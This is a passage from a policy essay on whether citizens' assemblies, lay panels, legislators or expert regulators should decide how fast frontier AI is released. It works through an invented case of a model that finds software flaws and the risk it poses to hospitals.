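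Suppose a company wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and a national regulator has the legal power to delay the release. Software makers could use the model to fix their products, but criminals could use it to attack hospitals that are slow to install the fixes. The case and its figures are invented.

Experts can estimate how well the model finds flaws, how quickly hospitals install fixes and whether criminals could get similar help elsewhere. From these they can estimate the number of extra attacks, but they may disagree. Suppose hospitals now suffer 250 serious attacks a year. Half the expert panel expects the release to add about two in the first year, and the other half expects about 40. If software makers and hospitals got the model three months before everyone else, the two estimates would fall to one and ten.

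Expertise cannot settle what to do with these numbers. A lay panel might tolerate a rise of a tenth, or 25 attacks a year, in return for safer software later. Immediate release would be within that limit if the regulator used the average of the two estimates, which is 21. But the panel might want the regulator to use the higher estimate, 40, because the patients never agreed to the risk. Only the staged release would then pass. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on which estimate people think the regulator should use.

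It also matters who bears the risk. A large bank can fix its systems in days, while a small rural hospital may need months, so the people who gain most from an early release differ from the patients whose operations would be cancelled. A lay panel might accept immediate release only if the company paid for the hospitals' repairs.

The final decision should rest with institutions that the public can hold to account. In this example the legislature sets the limits, and the regulator applies them and gives reasons that a court can review. Most of the slow work can happen before any particular model is ready:

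| When | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Expert panel | List the value choices that release decisions will raise |
| April to June | Lay panel of 100 | Recommend limits on risk, and say which estimate to use when experts disagree |
| July to September | Legislature | Accept, change or reject each limit, with published reasons |
| Days 1 to 14 after a company applies | Independent testers and expert panel | Test the model and publish the range of estimates, with any dissent |
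| Days 15 to 21 | Standing citizens' council | Advise whether the case fits the limits or raises something new |
| By day 30 | Regulator | Allow, stage or refuse the release, and explain why |
| Six months later | New lay panel | Compare the estimates with what happened, and reconsider the limits |

If the council thought the model posed a kind of harm that nobody had considered in the spring, the regulator could allow only a staged release for three months. That would leave time for the kind of hearing Pamuk proposes, on a question narrow enough for a jury to answer.

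### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A national regulator can hold back one model, but it can't stop companies in other countries from building a more dangerous one. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, agreed within days. Eleven days after the essay, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies could not slow down merely by agreeing to, and that a global citizens' assembly could help.

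Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to Rousseau's "stag hunt". A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter takes it only after losing faith in the others. In their comparison, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country could gain by racing ahead.

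A made-up example shows how fragile this is. If a stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a hare 6 and a failed hunt nothing, a hunter should wait only if the chance that all the others will hold is above 60 per cent. With five hunters who are each 90 per cent reliable, the chance that the other four all hold is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, so each should wait. If each is 85 per cent reliable, the chance is about 52 per cent, and everyone should go after hares.

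Rival AI companies and governments need assurance about each other's conduct more than they need force. Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But if a company engages the evaluators and sets the limits they judge it against, their findings cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

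Their argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so assurance doesn't help. A government that values winning above a safe, shared slowdown is in that position. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Beijing answered Amodei by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips (Eunews, *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road*, 2026). Amodei wrote that companies in democratic countries could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed. These statements don't prove that the two governments would refuse a slowdown they could verify, but they do suggest that the governments don't yet see a shared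 slowdown as a common goal.

An assembly also cannot inspect a data centre, so its members would have to rely on technical inspectors. A government that suspected cheating would want to see the inspectors' evidence for itself. The assembly could more plausibly set the standard that the inspectors apply, so that no competitor defines "slow enough". That would reduce the influence of advisers with a stake in the outcome and make an important value choice public. It would not settle disputes about the evidence, and a few hundred people drawn from the whole world would bring little local knowledge of any one place. Recruitment would also be hard, because a lottery needs the cooperation of governments whose citizens may not feel free to disagree with them.

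Organisers are already working on this idea. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a permanent global assembly was in preparation, though its first subject would be climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the UN's next global dialogue on the subject.

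### Speed and secrecy

*Radical Optionality* observes that AI advances within months, while regulators work at a pace that suited older technologies. A lay panel that needed three months to consider each new model would be too slow to be useful. The timetable above avoids this delay by settling the general limits first, but those limits could go out of date. At the growth rates the UN panel cites, the length of task that leading systems can complete might double between the lay panel's last meeting in June and a company's application in October. A limit on harm to hospitals would be less likely to go out of date in that time than a limit on test scores.

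Lay panels can also work faster than they usually do. Tang recalls that in 2024 Taiwan used text messages to recruit the 447 members of an online assembly on fraudulent advertisements. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore suggests holding a global deliberation in three stages, so that it has produced something if time runs out. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would lead to a global one.

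Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because users are not a representative sample of humanity and the models summarising their views would have their own biases. The companies that own the chatbots would also be running a consultation about themselves. Because the process is meant to overcome suspicion of interested advisers, the UN or another outside body would need to control the questions and the analysis.

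DemocracyNext's *AI governance* answers more boldly that deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them safer and more legitimate. This will persuade people who already want a slower pace, but a delay does not help if it applies in only one country.

Secrecy is a harder problem. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* warns that giving an assembly the details it would need to diagnose an incident could be dangerous. A panel deciding how much risk to accept needs much less detail. In the hospital example, its members would need to know how many hospital systems the testers had broken into, but not how they did it.

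Council members who saw only a summary couldn't check that it was honest. A few members with security clearance could read the full results and tell the others whether the summary was fair, but the government would decide who got clearance, and everyone else would have to trust a few people they didn't know. Where the dangerous details are the main evidence, lay deliberation can probably do little more than set limits beforehand and review the decision later.

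### Competence and capture

In 1976, nine residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned enough about recombinant DNA to write sensible rules for it, which counts against the view that AI is too technical for laypeople. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) presents the episode as a model for AI and credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry, though having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped. Pamuk thinks citizen jurors need some scientific literacy but not a doctorate.

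Cambridge is only a partly encouraging precedent, because its board could build on guidelines that scientists had already written, whereas researchers still disagree about how to test frontier models. Ordinary people could learn enough to judge how many extra attacks on hospitals are too many, but they, like many experts, would find it much harder to judge whether a test had measured the right thing.

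Capture by organised interests is a serious risk in every design. Companies cannot easily lobby panel members before a lottery has chosen them, but they can try to influence the question, the briefing and the choice of witnesses, as Petit and Oleart's account of the Belgian panel suggests. A standing council is more exposed because its members are known for months or years. Stern worries that the most engaged and extreme groups could take over Pamuk's hearings. He thinks she would probably reply that it is better for those groups to face cross-examination in public than to work out of sight.

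The risk of lobbying is a reason to protect a lay panel more than a reason not to have one, since elected politicians and expert committees are lobbied too. Companies and their critics could each choose some of the witnesses, and every panel member could publish a list of their contacts with either side.

### Who gave the panel its authority?

The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects to giving such panels power even if they are competent and honest. She argues that government by lottery empowers "the tiny, tiny few" to think and decide for everyone else. In her view, other citizens cannot hold the panel to account or shape its agenda, and must defer to it blindly (quoted in *Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024), a hostile blog post). The members may resemble the population, but nobody authorised them to speak for it. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic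 Shortcuts*, compares them to populists, who also claim to embody the people.

Making the panel advisory does not fully solve the problem. Lafont (2017) points out that if the public has the final say but never hears the panel's reasons, it will base its decision on the same uninformed opinions as before, and the panel will have achieved nothing. The same could happen in a legislature whose members read only the panel's list of recommendations.

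The usual reply is that nobody can study every question, so people always rely on others for most of them. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) adds that this deference need not be blind if an elected chamber has to consider whatever a randomly chosen chamber passes, because the public can then watch and object. That is a good reason to send a lay panel's limits on AI risk through a legislature, as in the example, and to require debates like East Belgium's.

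In passages from her book quoted in *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), Lafont values lay panels for including marginalised people and for giving minorities a tool to challenge an entrenched majority. For example, a lay panel might conclude that an AI release treated rural patients unfairly when most voters had not thought about them. The patients could then use the panel's non-binding report to press their case.

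Frontier AI also complicates Lafont's argument. A model released in California could help criminals attack a hospital in Kenya. The hospital's patients did not elect American legislators and have no more control over them than over a panel chosen by lot. This strengthens the case for hearing people in other countries, but it does not give a global assembly the authority that Lafont says it lacks.

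### Leaving it to legislators or regulators

Some people would leave these choices to elected politicians. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules for AI, and that no single company or interest group should decide how fast it advances. OpenAI has an obvious interest in those rules. Still, voters can remove legislators but not jurors, and legislators can weigh AI against everything else the government has to pay for.

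Abiri (2026) argues on theoretical grounds in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that AI rules should come from institutions people already recognise, because people accept power more readily from them. Fair procedures cannot give a company the public's authority to make rules. A new citizens' council might have a similar problem in a country with no tradition of such councils.

Legislators also already have some idea of what people want. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls are less useful for working out how much progress people would give up for how much safety, which is the kind of question a lay panel has time to consider.

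Others would rely on expert regulators, who can demand documents, keep secrets and act within days. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the law can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests domestic rules on when companies can develop systems above a specified capability level. The public might well accept regulation by experts. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI, and in Graham's experiment expert advice also added more legitimacy than a citizens' assembly.

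A regulator would still have to choose the level of capability that triggers its rules, and that choice depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. Older committees have lost trust by making such choices privately and calling them technical. The regulator could address much of the case for a lay panel, without convening one, by publishing the level, explaining the trade-off and asking the legislature to vote on it.
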